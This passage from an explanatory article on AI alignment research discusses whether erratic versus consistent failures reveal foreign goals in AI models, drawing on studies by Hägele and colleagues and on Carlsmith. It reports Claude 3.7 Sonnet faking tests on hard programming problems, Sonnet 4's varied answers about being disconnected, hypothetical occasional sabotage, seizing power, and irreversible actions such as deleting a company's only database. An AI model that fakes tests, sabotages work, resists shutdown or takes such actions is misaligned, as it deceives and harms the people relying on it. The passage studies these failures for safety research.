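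### Why erratic failures are poor evidence of a foreign goal

In one of the safety tests, Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently almost every time. If it had a stable goal of staying switched on, its answers should have had more in common. Someone who saw only the most alarming answer might have inferred a survival drive, while a different answer might have led them to infer the opposite.

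But erratic failures don't rule out a goal unlike a person's. A beginner at chess tries to win every game and loses each one in a different way. A model could also act on a bad goal only occasionally. If it sabotaged its work in the same way once in every ten attempts and did the work properly the other nine times, most of its error would count as variance, as in the last row of the table.

Consistent errors don't prove that a system has a goal. Someone who believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will keep making the same mistake without wanting anything unusual. To show that a model has a goal, researchers would need to see it reach the same result by different routes, and try another when they block one. Successful attacks and multiple-choice scores don't provide that evidence.

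The study also used tasks for which the researchers thought developers had rewarded roughly the right thing. When developers reward the wrong thing, a capable model may pursue it very consistently. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often faked tests on hard programming problems. If its training rewarded passing tests, the developers had accidentally given it that goal, so the goal was not foreign. Hägele and colleagues expect this kind of bias to dominate as models improve, because better models will make fewer errors of the other kinds. They conclude that researchers should focus relatively more on badly chosen rewards.

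### Accidents without a motive

An AI system can do serious harm without having a harmful goal. Hägele and colleagues expect failures that resemble industrial accidents. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry while the reactor melts down.

Erratic failures can also be harder to fix. If a model always makes the same mistake, testers will probably notice it and can check whether a repair has worked. If it fails once in 5,000 attempts, a thousand tests will miss the failure about 82% of the time. Testers who do see the failure may be unable to reproduce it.

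Carlsmith hopes that models with alien motives could be safe enough if they reliably followed instructions and refused opportunities to seize power. Refusing only most of the time would not be enough. The models would not need to want the same future as people, and their motives could be somewhat wrong without causing a disaster. Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to depend on alien motives in systems smarter than people.

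Averaging several attempts makes a model more consistent. In the study, the variance of o4-mini's answers to science questions was roughly inversely proportional to the number of attempts averaged, while the bias stayed the same. This works for questions because nothing happens until the model gives its final answer, but an agent can't retry an irreversible action, such as deleting a company's only copy of a database.
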